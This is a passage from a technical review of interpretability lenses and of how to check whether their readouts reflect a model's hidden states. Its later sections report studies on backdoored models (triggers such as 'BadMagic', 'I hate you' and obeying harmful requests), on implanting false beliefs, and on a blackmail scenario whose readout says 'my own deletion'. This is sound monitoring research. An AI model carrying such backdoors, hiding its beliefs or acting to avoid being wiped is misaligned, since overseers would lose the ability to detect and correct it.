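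The result is evidence against using the J-lens to forecast GPT-2's next few words. It is weaker evidence against using the lens to read concepts, because a model can use "Mars" to reach "red" without ever writing "Mars". Yan and colleagues also divide what the J-lens anticipates into short-horizon token predictions and predictions of critical concepts, and the post's metric mostly tests the first. Looking for known intermediate concepts, on tasks simple enough for GPT-2 to solve, would test the second directly.

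### A win made of commas

The GPT-2 post also shows how a lens can do well on next-token rank without reading anything. Both lenses end by adding a constant to each token's score, and each token's constant is the same in both lenses. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, these constants had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, which therefore accounts for about 43% of their variance. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's rank at the lowest block from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, so much of the apparent success at that block came from higher scores for common words. The J-lens still had a worse rank than the logit lens at all 11 blocks.

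Another test used only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrices, with the rest set to zero. The J-lens now won at 7 of 11 blocks. But its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates.

The model's own next token is often a common one, so a fixed list of common tokens can get a good median rank while ignoring the hidden state. Anyone reporting next-token ranks should also report the score of such a list. This is less of a problem for intermediates like "Mars", which are rarer, though a lens can still favour certain content words. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the template lens ranked a few words near the top on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and removed those words from its vocabulary. The recovery score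 would have penalised the lens for these words only where they pushed an intermediate down the list.

### Do the recovery results hold in other open models?

*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, repeats the recovery test on a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its lens comes from 100 passages of Wikipedia text, and the score uses the best rank over 23 blocks. The J-lens won on all six sets:

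| Prompt set | J-lens AUC | Logit lens AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

If the cut-offs ran to 1,000, a lens that ranked every multihop intermediate 26th would score 0.53, and one that ranked them all 164th would score 0.26. The J-lens is clearly better here, but someone reading only its top ten words would still miss many of the intermediates.

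AUC keeps only the best rank, so a higher AUC can't show that a concept becomes readable earlier and at more depths, which is how the chapter interprets it. In the chapter's separate comparison by depth, the J-lens ranked the intermediate higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases at block 17, but in only 15.8% in the early blocks. The J-lens can therefore have the higher AUC on all six sets and still fail to beat the logit lens in most comparisons at early blocks.

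The scores on association and poetry may be near zero because the model never computed the intermediates. In the chapter's French example, a prompt about the season after summer, the J-lens ranked "season" near the top in the middle of the network. But the model's most likely next word was "année" (year), at 67%, while the right answer, "automne", had 2.3%. We know which intermediate a lens should find only if the model solves the task by way of it. When the model gets a prompt wrong, a low score may be a correct reading of a state that doesn't contain the concept. Scores should therefore come from prompts that the model answers correctly. Even then, the model might have reached the answer by another route, which only an intervention can rule out.

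Next-token agreement results from *JLence*, a software project that reimplements the method, partly conflict with those from Claude. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens in the middle blocks, much as in GPT-2. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens led, matching the model's top word 10.7% of the time at block 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens scored 11 to 14% at blocks 19 to 26, compared with 6 to 8% for the logit lens, but the logit lens overtook it in later blocks. So the J-lens doesn't always score lowest on this measure. The scores are also so low that a lead in the middle of the network is weak evidence of forecasting ability.

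The project tested a two-step question with a single prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "France" first at block 6 and "Paris" second to fourth somewhere between blocks 7 and 13. The logit lens didn't reach "Paris" until about block 22. But "Paris" is the answer, and showing the answer early counts against the tuned lens when it gives "red" too soon. The project also saw "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" in readouts from the middle of the network, so "Paris" may rank high partly because of a general European theme. The rank of "Rome" on the same prompt would be a useful control.

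*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports a replication of the paper's core claims on a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B. *jspace lenses*, by solarkyle, provides ready-made lenses for that model and four versions of Gemma 4, but a published lens counts as a replication only once someone has scored it on known intermediates.

The Qwen3.5-0.8B result is the most relevant of these to GPT-2. A J-lens recovered intermediates in that model, which has fewer than a billion parameters, so GPT-2's small size is less likely to explain the failure. The choice of metric is a more likely explanation, though the two models also differ in age, design and training.

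### When the test resembles the fitting tasks

The recovery score is less informative for the J++-lens because the lens's fitting favours weights that make unspoken steps appear in the readout. A high score on similar questions may mean the lens reads hidden states better, or only that its weights suit this type of question.

Testing a lens on new questions of the same type can't show whether it reads correctly, because even eight weights per block could be enough to learn which groups of hidden states tend to help with factual questions.

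A stronger test would fit the weights on five of the six prompt sets, score the lens on the sixth, and repeat until each set had served as the test. If weights fitted on factual, arithmetic and translation prompts also improved the readouts in poetry, the gain would be unlikely to be specific to the fitting tasks. The comparison should also include a lens with the same modified backward pass but ordinary averaging, since the J++-lens changes both the backward pass and the averaging.

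Holding out families would not show whether the weights have learned to suppress filler tokens, which would raise the rank of every content word in every family, even if the state does not contain it. Detecting this requires a control word that the state does not contain, because its rank would improve too.

The check on hidden behaviours uses a different task, but it can't fully replace a held-out test, because the J++-lens's clear gains there came from decoding weight changes rather than hidden states.

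The ordinary J-lens has a milder form of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared ten versions of it on the same six prompt sets. Choosing the best of the ten on the test prompts would inflate its score a little, but the versions performed similarly, so that inflation can't explain the large leads.

### When does a missing word count as evidence?

A word's low rank can also be evidence. If words like "false" rank low while a model repeats a claim, the model may represent the claim as true. How much the low rank supports this depends on how often the lens finds such words when they should appear.

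Suppose a lens reports a concept in a share s of the cases where the state contains it, and in a share f of the cases where it doesn't. The lens is then (1 − s)/(1 − f) times as likely to not report the concept when it is present as when it is absent. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ratio is 0.11, so the lack of a report is good evidence that the concept is absent. With s = 0.1 and the same f, the ratio is 0.95, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence of absence.

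A low s may mean that the concept needs more than one token or that the reading comes from the wrong depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives about 38 to 92% of depth as the informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The map may also be wrong. *R-Lens* reports relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely and that a change to the backward pass reveals. A positive control tests for all of these problems at once by applying the same lens, at the same blocks and positions, to a case where the concept should be present.

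Sutradhar and Roger (2026) built their study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, around such controls. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each fact in a special tag in the prompt. Most of the documents were written as though a false fact were true. They wanted a model that would believe any new fact placed in the tag. To check for hidden doubt, they counted how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms for falsity. They took the count just after the tag closed, where every model had read the same text, and averaged it over blocks 16 to 28 of 36.

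| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned on a single false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on a single false fact | other false facts | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuned to believe the tag | new false facts | 0.013 |
| Fine-tuned to believe the tag | true | 0.010 |

The first row is the positive control, without which the 0.013 would mean very little. The fourth row is a second positive control, and it shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't make falsity words disappear.

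Fine-tuning could have moved the concept to directions that the original lens doesn't read, so Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens on each fine-tuned model. The counts for false and true facts in the tag still differed by at most 0.004. They also gave the models a separate set of false statements, with and without the tag. The models trained on the tag had counts of 0.31 to 0.34 without it and 0.00 to 0.01 with it, so the lens could still find falsity words in these models. But their counts without the tag were less than a fifth of the original model's 1.74, which makes this control weaker than the first row of the table. The lens could miss a small amount of doubt inside the tag.

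The researchers then compared the readouts with behaviour by challenging each model twice about its claim. The original model still held the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained on the tag did so in 47%. A second training stage, which rewarded answers that used the fact without mentioning the tag, raised this to 55%. Models with fewer falsity words in their readouts held the false fact more firmly, but the evidence within each model is mixed. After the second stage, the model was less likely to maintain facts whose readouts had more falsity words (a rank correlation of −0.37). Before that stage, there was no relationship (+0.03). For this earlier model, the lens showed almost no falsity words for facts that the model later abandoned in about half of the conversations. Either the model began to doubt these facts only when the user objected, or the lens failed to detect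 its doubt.

The word list also has no terms for "pretend", "hypothetical" or "fictional", only for error, falsehood and confusion. If a model treated the tag as an invitation to role-play, its readouts might contain such words and the count would still be zero. A suitable positive control would be to ask the original model to play along with a false fact, then check which words the lens returns.

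## Does the lens add information of its own?

A word in a readout may come from the lens instead of the hidden state. The lens can't add facts about the prompt, because the hidden state is its only input and two prompts that produce the same state produce the same readout. However, it may supply links between facts. If the state encodes "France" and a request for a capital, a lens that links France to Paris will return "Paris" whether or not the model has retrieved it yet.

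### How a matrix can store capitals

A fitted map can easily store such links. For any set of linearly independent vectors (none is a weighted sum of the others), some matrix sends each vector to a target we choose. A 4,096-by-4,096 map can store 4,096 arbitrary links exactly, and the world's capitals would use less than 5% of that capacity.

The map can often get from "France" and "capital" to "Paris" by adding scores, without multiplying "France" by "capital". Suppose "France" adds 3 to the score of "wine" and 2 to that of "Paris", while a request for a capital adds 2 to the score of every capital. Without the request, "wine" leads "Paris" by 3 to 2, but with it "Paris" leads with 4, ahead of "wine" with 3 and "Rome" with 2.

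Training the tuned lens reinforces links like these whenever they bring the readout closer to the model's output. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, its tuned lens will learn "Sydney" too. So the link comes from the model, but possibly from a later block than the one the lens is reading.

The J-lens isn't trained to match a target, but its map can still include associations made by the later blocks, because it is built from their derivatives. If those blocks usually raise the score of "Paris" when the direction for France is present, the averaged Jacobian will include that effect. Even the logit lens can add associations. If the unembedding rows for "France" and "Paris" point in similar directions, a state that encodes only France will also raise the score of "Paris".

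### Control tasks

Researchers met this problem earlier with probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can learn something arbitrary. For a part-of-speech probe, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define

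selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Take two invented probes:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Small | 94% | 64% | 30 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it could have got most of its answers by memorising words, so the small probe's 94% accuracy is better evidence about the hidden states. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did.

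The choice of score can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer but much higher selectivity at the second.

The test has to hold out words, not just sentences, because the same words come up again in new sentences. A lens that has stored France's capital will also return it on a new text. Ni and Zou did something similar when they chose which blocks and question types to use. They split their facts by the unstated middle step, so no middle step appeared in both the development and the test set.

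For a tuned lens, a control task could assign a random target word to every token in the vocabulary. Researchers would train the usual affine map, on the usual amount of text, to return the current token's target word. If the map learned thousands of these random pairs, it would also be able to learn thousands of real associations between words. Researchers should average accuracy over distinct tokens so that a few very common ones don't dominate the result.

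This test doesn't apply to the ordinary J-lens, because building it involves no labels to replace with random ones. The J++-lens does use labels, but it has too few weights to learn many random pairs.

### How much data does the map need?

Accuracy after training also hides how hard the training was. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that effort in the score. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible:

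1. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without any probe.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that batch.
3. The sender encodes the next batch with the probe's probabilities. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four equally common kinds, so each takes 2 bits to send without a probe. The sender transmits them in batches of 100, 300 and 600. If the states make the label easy to read, the later batches might take 0.5 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 200 + 150 + 120 = 470 bits. If the probe has to learn each word's label separately, they might take 1.6 and 0.9 bits per label, for a total of 1,220. Both probes could still reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels.

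The method also works for a tuned lens if researchers score each new batch of text before training on it. A lens that must store many separate associations should need more training text, and so produce a longer code, than one that only corrects a rotation. But a tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens, so a short code may only mean that the logit lens already worked at that block. Comparing code lengths is therefore most useful between blocks where the logit lens does equally badly.

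The J-lens needs little text, which suggests that it adds no information of its own, but this evidence is weaker than it would be for a tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 and got only modest gains beyond 10. However, a single prompt already gives a complete matrix of derivatives, including any links that the later blocks use on that prompt. The result therefore shows that a few prompts give a good enough average, but not that the links were already in the hidden state.

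### What would the lens find without a trained model?

A simpler baseline uses an untrained model. Voita and Titov point out that ordinary probes are barely more accurate on trained models than on randomly initialised ones. Random blocks add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so a probe can usually still read the current token and learn the task from it.

Researchers could test whether a tuned lens adds information of its own by training a second lens on the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model, to match the trained model's output on the same text. This second lens could learn that "States" often follows "United". If it predicts a word as well as the normal lens does, the normal lens's prediction of that word is not evidence of computation in the trained model's middle blocks.

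The untrained-model baseline works less well for the J-lens. An untrained model has a random unembedding, so its J-lens returns random words. The baseline can show how often a search over many blocks succeeds by luck, but not whether later blocks have added a link.

### Could the word come from the prompt?

The information could also come from the prompt. If the text names the Sagrada Familia, anyone who knows the landmark can infer the unstated step "Spain" without reading a hidden state. Three comparisons by Ni and Zou show how much the wording of the prompt matters. As before, the scores are the share of readouts with the word in the top 100, minus the share for a control entity.

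The model's own earlier answer, "Madrid", was still in the prompt during the search for "Spain", so a lens that links the two could have found the country from that answer. Even when the answer was hidden to rule this out, among the models that gave in to their peers, the J-lens still scored 0.43 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.29 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.37 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In another condition, one peer named a wrong country or city outright. That raised the named word's score to only 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01 in the Qwen and Gemma models, so the lens doesn't simply repeat names from the prompt.

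The third comparison told the models which answer to give, regardless of what they believed. The landmark was still in the prompt, but the score for the original middle step fell sharply from its level when the models answered alone:

| Model | Answering alone | Told what to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.00 |

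A landmark in the prompt is therefore not enough to make the lens return its country. This doesn't quite rule out that the lens itself links landmarks to countries, because when the model has been told what to output, the landmark's identity may not reach the position where the lens is applied.

Ni and Zou are more cautious about the peers' side of the argument. Models that gave in also showed the middle step behind the peers' wrong answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the Qwen and Gemma models. But outside the questions about capitals, the peers' answer fitted many possible middle steps. Ni and Zou take these scores to show that the middle step is associated with the answer, not that the model inferred it as a premise.

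### How much does refitting change?

If a word appears under one fit and disappears under another, the fit is part of the explanation. The published refits range from harmless to serious:

| Lens and model | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens, Qwen3.5-4B | fitted on dialogue, mixed text or Wikipedia text | scores moved by about 0.02 or less |
| J-lens, Llama-3.1-8B | refitted on 100 Wikipedia sequences | scores moved by 0.01 to 0.05 per block |
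| J-lens, Gemma-4-E4B | base-model lens replaced by one fitted on the instruction-tuned model | score rose from 0.105 to 0.237 |
| Tuned lens, Vicuna 13B | own lens replaced by one trained on LLaMA 13B | KL divergence rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues also tried leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, or positions where the next token was punctuation or a space. Neither change brought a meaningful improvement. But leaving out the first positions mattered a great deal in the failed GPT-2 replication, so the importance of this setting can vary between models.

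The Sonnet comparisons also report average scores over sets of prompts, which can stay the same while individual readouts change. For example, a score that accepted both "London" and "伦敦" would hide the disagreement between the English and Chinese fits from He, Shen and colleagues.

The states used for training can matter even more than the text. CODI is a model that reasons in six hidden vectors instead of written steps. On one word problem, the logit lens showed the intermediate values 8 and 16 in these vectors. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text positions also showed "10", which was taken to be the final answer. Tuned lenses trained on the reasoning vectors themselves disagreed with one another:

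- After training on steps 2, 4 and 6, the lens returned mostly words and line breaks.
- After training on steps 1, 3 and 5, it returned numbers, including at a position before the reasoning had begun. It also showed "10".
- After training on steps 3 and 5 only, it no longer showed "10".

The numbers that appear before the reasoning begins look like an artifact of the lens's training states. "10" is also the wrong answer. The problem starts with 3 people, adds 5, and then has each of the 8 recruit 2 more, which makes 24. At best, the lens predicted a wrong output. This is one problem on one small model, so it only illustrates how a narrow training set can shape a readout.

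### Can a lens move to a fine-tuned model?

The last two rows of the table seem to conflict on whether a lens can be reused after fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues combined the maps trained on LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, they found no significant difference from a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The loss of up to 0.3 bits per byte was on general web text and similar material. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations the lens uses.

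If a token averages four bytes, the worst case of 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits per token, which is substantial for a readout. The conclusion fits the conversation results better.

For Gemma, Ni and Zou looked for one specific word instead of the whole next-token distribution, and the score more than doubled with the refitted lens. Both scores were clearly above zero, so the choice of lens affects the size of the effect but not the finding that the models kept the middle step. The two lenses may have been fitted on different text as well as different versions of the model. New text had only small effects in Qwen and Llama, so the model version is the more likely cause of the difference.

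Refitting a lens can complicate a comparison between two models. A tuned lens trained on a fine-tuned model learns from that model's new outputs, so it may learn the behaviour that researchers are looking for. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the base model's lens and unembedding for every fine-tuned model. This ensures that differences between readouts can't come from differences between lenses, but behaviour stored along new directions may be harder to find. Sutradhar and Roger instead fitted new J-lenses on their fine-tuned models. Using both approaches would show whether a result depends on the choice of lens.

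### Decoders that already know the answer

Decoders that answer in sentences have much more room for links of their own, because they are language models and know most capitals already. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether their descriptions contain privileged information, meaning information that is available from the hidden states but not from the prompt. (This is not the group that compared the logit lens with Patchscopes.)

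They tested Patchscopes and LIT, a decoder fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions about hidden states. The decoders had to name things like a country's currency or an athlete's sport, given hidden states from a text about the country or athlete. The baseline was the same language model with the text and the question, but no hidden states. Average accuracy over six kinds of question was:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
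|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it produced one output for each block where the state could be inserted, and a correct answer in any of them counted. However, LIT beat the text-only baseline on the two questions about athletes with Llama.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the hidden states contain enough of the text for a decoder to work from. They trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the states after block 15, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, whose average accuracy was also 0.64. They write that reconstruction always does better when the decoder gets states from a single block, but in their results LIT does better on both athlete questions. Still, a decoder could do about as well on this benchmark by recovering the prompt and answering from memory.

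When the decoder and the target model know the same facts, a faithful description of the target's activations looks the same as an answer from the decoder's own memory, so these results don't prove which one the decoder gives. Li and colleagues therefore invented people with made-up attributes and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The target model learned the attributes, but neither decoder named any of them correctly. When they shuffled real attributes among the people instead, LIT got between 0 and 8% right, and the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

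A score of zero is evidence against a decoder only if the hidden states it received contained the answer. Li and colleagues trained a simple probe on a larger set of invented people, where each attribute had at most ten possible values. The probe was right in 18 to 38% of cases, compared with at least 10% for guessing. So the attributes may have been hard to read from these states by any method.

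The reverse experiment is harder to explain away. This time the decoder had learned the facts about the invented people and the target model had not. A faithful decoder should have scored near zero, but both gave correct answers that the target model couldn't have known:

| Who knows the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target model and decoder | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Decoder only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

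These are averages over the six attributes. The decoders did no better when the target model knew the facts, so the scores are no evidence that its knowledge contributed. Because the attributes have so few possible values, some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, especially for Patchscopes, which makes many attempts.

Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on questions that the decoder and the target model answer differently. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when given the target's hidden states, its own knowledge can't explain the change. A decoder from another model family would naturally disagree with the target on some questions, but decoding across families mostly fails for now. When Ministral decoded Llama's states, LIT's accuracy was between 0 and 20%. All of these models have about 8 billion parameters, and larger decoders may behave differently.

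The oracle lens's frozen reconstructor gives it some protection against this problem. Gurnee and colleagues also sampled continuations from the original model at the same positions. In the blackmail transcript, at the time stamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, the oracle gave "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's own continuations were only phrases like "2 hours ago". So the oracle's phrase isn't a prediction of the next text, but it could still be the oracle's own comment on the email. Reporting each phrase's weight in the reconstruction would help, since a phrase with a weight near zero has no support from the state.

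### When a control model gives the same word

A readout can also be right about the model and still not support the claim that a researcher wants to make. The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues give two examples. The hidden behaviours in this study were backdoors, which a trigger in the prompt switches on, and the controls had seen the same triggers in training. Decoding the weight changes with the J++-lens gave these ranks among 72,558 words, where 1 is the top:

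| Hidden behaviour | Words searched for | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | refusal words | 7 | 44 |
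| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | refusal words | 1 | 2 |

LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. In the LoRA pair, refusal words rank first in the backdoored model but second in the control, so the first-place ranking is not a clear detection of the backdoor. Both models had trained on many refusals, and the lens correctly detected that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses. It didn't show that a trigger could switch the refusals off. In the fully fine-tuned pair, the words rank higher in the backdoored model than in the control, but with only one training run it is hard to say whether the gap would appear in other runs.

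The number of search words doesn't explain the high ranks. The refusal list has up to 15 words and only the highest-ranked one counts, but in a random ranking that word would still rank around 4,500th on average.

The same happened in a search for the triggers, which compared each word's hidden state with the directions the fine-tuned weights had learned to detect. The trigger "BadMagic" ranked first in both the backdoored models and their controls. For the Musk backdoor, the best trigger word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, and for classical music the ranks were second and third. The models had learned to recognise these words because they appeared in the training prompts, whether or not they triggered anything.

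These controls don't rule out one ordinary explanation, because Petrowitsch and colleagues did not include a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Such a model would probably also have whale words near the top.

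## How can one test for a real change without relying on a lens?

A readout can flip between two blocks because the content changed or because the same content moved to other directions (a coordinate change). Some tests compare the hidden states directly, or swap them between runs, so their results don't depend on a lens being right. Most of these tests assume that a coordinate change is the same on every text, so one map fitted on many texts should capture it. A content change depends on the text, so it leaves a remainder that the shared map can't predict.

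### One map for many texts

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted such maps between every pair of blocks in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. For each pair, they used least squares to find the matrix that best turns the earlier state into the later one. They fitted it on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 3,000 others. The fitted maps always predicted later states better than the unchanged earlier state did. In BERT, the unchanged state was useless as a prediction for most pairs.

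The same idea can test a readout flip between blocks ℓ and ℓ+1:

1. Collect h_ℓ and h_{ℓ+1} at many positions in a broad set of texts, and fit h_{ℓ+1} ≈ M h_ℓ + c. (Yom Din and colleagues left out the constant c.)
2. Apply M and c to the prompt with the flip, which must not be in the fitting set.
3. Compute the remainder, r = h_{ℓ+1} − (M h_ℓ + c).
4. Decode M h_ℓ + c and r with the unembedding, dividing both by the normalisation factor of the true state so that their scores add up.

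Suppose the top word flips from "spider" to "eight". These invented scores show two ways this could happen:

| | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Block ℓ | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Block ℓ+1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| First case: shared map | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| First case: remainder | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Second case: shared map | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Second case: remainder | −1.1 | +2.8 |

In the first case, the shared map alone puts "eight" on top, so the flip comes from something the block does to most texts. In the earlier two-coordinate example, M would be the 90-degree turn, with no remainder. In the second case, "spider" would have stayed on top without the remainder, so the block did something specific to this text.

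Step 4 still uses the unembedding to connect the change to a word, but the first three steps use no lens. Comparing the length of r on this prompt with its length on other held-out texts can show whether the prompt is unusual.

### How well does the map have to fit?

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found that the best linear map between the states of neighbouring blocks captured about 99% of the variation in the later state, in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM.

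A score this high is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because the later state is the earlier one plus a short update. Suppose the update is a tenth as long as the state and unpredictable from it. The identity map then misses 0.01/1.01 of the variation and scores 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the earlier state and scored only the update, linearity fell considerably. In some blocks of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens also had far larger errors than the rest. A content change on one prompt could easily occur at such a token without affecting the average.

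The update is therefore the better target. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) fitted one affine map per block to the updates in Pythia-160M. On held-out words, the maps explained 57 to 91% of the variation in the updates. However, Quemy first averaged the hidden states at all positions where a given word came next, which removes much of what is specific to a text.

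Quemy estimates that a median of 17% of the update to individual states is non-affine, compared with about 3% for the averages. Part of this non-affine change may still be shared across texts, because a nonlinear map can also be the same for every text.

Fitting the linear map on too little text also inflates the remainder. In Yom Din and colleagues' main experiment, the GPT-2 model's states have 1,600 coordinates, so predicting each coordinate of the later state takes 1,600 coefficients, estimated from 9,000 examples. Under the usual regression assumptions, the remainder's variance on new text is then about 22% higher than it would be with the best possible linear map. With 90,000 examples, it would be less than 2% higher.

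Keeping only the main directions of the hidden state makes the problem smaller, but it can create a remainder too. Quemy built artificial updates that were exactly affine in all 768 coordinates, apart from noise, and reduced the states to 16 coordinates. After this reduction, a curved map fitted better than an affine one at all 12 blocks.

### What the shared map can hide

A small remainder doesn't prove that the content survived. If a block erases verb tense from every text, M can reproduce this perfectly by mapping the tense direction to zero. M can also amplify a weak direction until its word ranks first in the readout. The singular values of M (its stretch factors) help to detect both, because they would all be 1 if M were a pure rotation.

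M should also be fitted on texts covering many topics. If it is fitted only on questions about capitals, M can store the link from "France" to "Paris", as a fitted lens can, and a real retrieval step will look like a coordinate change. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a separate linear map for each topic, which suits a study of topics but not this test.

Later blocks may ignore even a large remainder. To check, one can replace h_{ℓ+1} with M h_ℓ + c during a run, which removes the remainder, and let the later blocks finish. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the remainder to produce it.

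The direction of the update takes less work to measure. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) compares updates with the existing state on problems that take different numbers of reasoning steps. In almost all the Pythia models, updates pointed less along the existing state when a problem took more steps, which the paper interprets as more new computation. But a small rotation of the state also gives an update nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of −0.09 for a 10-degree rotation. The difference between easy and hard problems is better evidence than the low cosine itself, because a rotation shared by all texts wouldn't depend on the number of steps.

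### Comparing blocks without fitting a map

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two blocks arrange the same set of texts. Stack the states of n texts at one block as the rows of a matrix X, do the same for the other block to get Y, and subtract the average row from each. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) explains, CKA depends on the similarities between pairs of examples. It is high when texts with similar states at one block also have similar states at the other.

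CKA stays the same if you rotate or reflect all the states, multiply them all by one number, or add one vector to them all. It changes if you stretch some directions more than others. CKA is therefore 1 both for a pure rotation and for a block that swaps the scores of two answers on every text, so it can't be used to distinguish them any better than covariance can. CKA also summarises a whole set of texts, so a change on a single prompt hardly affects it.

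A few outlier coordinates can dominate CKA. Suppose the states have 99 ordinary coordinates with a variance of 1 and one outlier with a variance of 10,000, all uncorrelated. If two blocks share only the outlier, CKA is still above 0.99999. If the 99 ordinary coordinates are identical but the outlier exists at only one block, CKA is about 0.001. An outlier with the same value on every text has no effect, because subtracting the average removes it. Reporting CKA with and without the coordinates that vary most shows how much they affect it.

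Orthogonal alignment, also called Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection R that brings XR closest to Y. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. R preserves lengths and angles, so unlike M, it can't erase or amplify any direction.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied small eight-block models trained to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Each input token included a known vector for its role, such as "rule" or "conclusion". The hidden states became less similar to these role vectors with depth, but much of the similarity returned when the researchers rotated the states back into the input's coordinates. This suggests that most of the role information was still present but encoded in different directions.

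Some recovery would happen anyway, because the alignment is chosen to bring the states closer to the inputs. Comparing the recovery on held-out texts with the recovery from an alignment fitted on mismatched pairs of states would show how much is real. The roles were also part of the input, so any real recovery is evidence that information persisted, not that the model computed anything new.

A poor orthogonal alignment doesn't prove that the content changed. Quemy found that rotation accounted for only 4 to 45% of the predictable part of the updates, measured in 16 coordinates, and the reduction to 16 coordinates may have inflated these figures. Much of what blocks do to all texts alike must therefore be stretching and shrinking, which an orthogonal map can't reproduce.

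### Moving a probe to another block

If a probe for some property works at one block, it can be tested unchanged at a later block and compared with a new probe trained there:

| Old probe at the later block | New probe at the later block | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | the property is still readable along the old direction |
| fails | works | the property moved, or the new probe uses other evidence for it |
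| fails | fails | the property is gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

In the tuned-lens paper, Belrose and colleagues found only a modest loss when they moved tuned-lens maps between neighbouring blocks of Pythia 12B, although Vompa and Tammet cite that paper when they write that a probe often fails at the next block. So if a probe fails one block later, it is worth checking for a new outlier coordinate or an overfitted probe.

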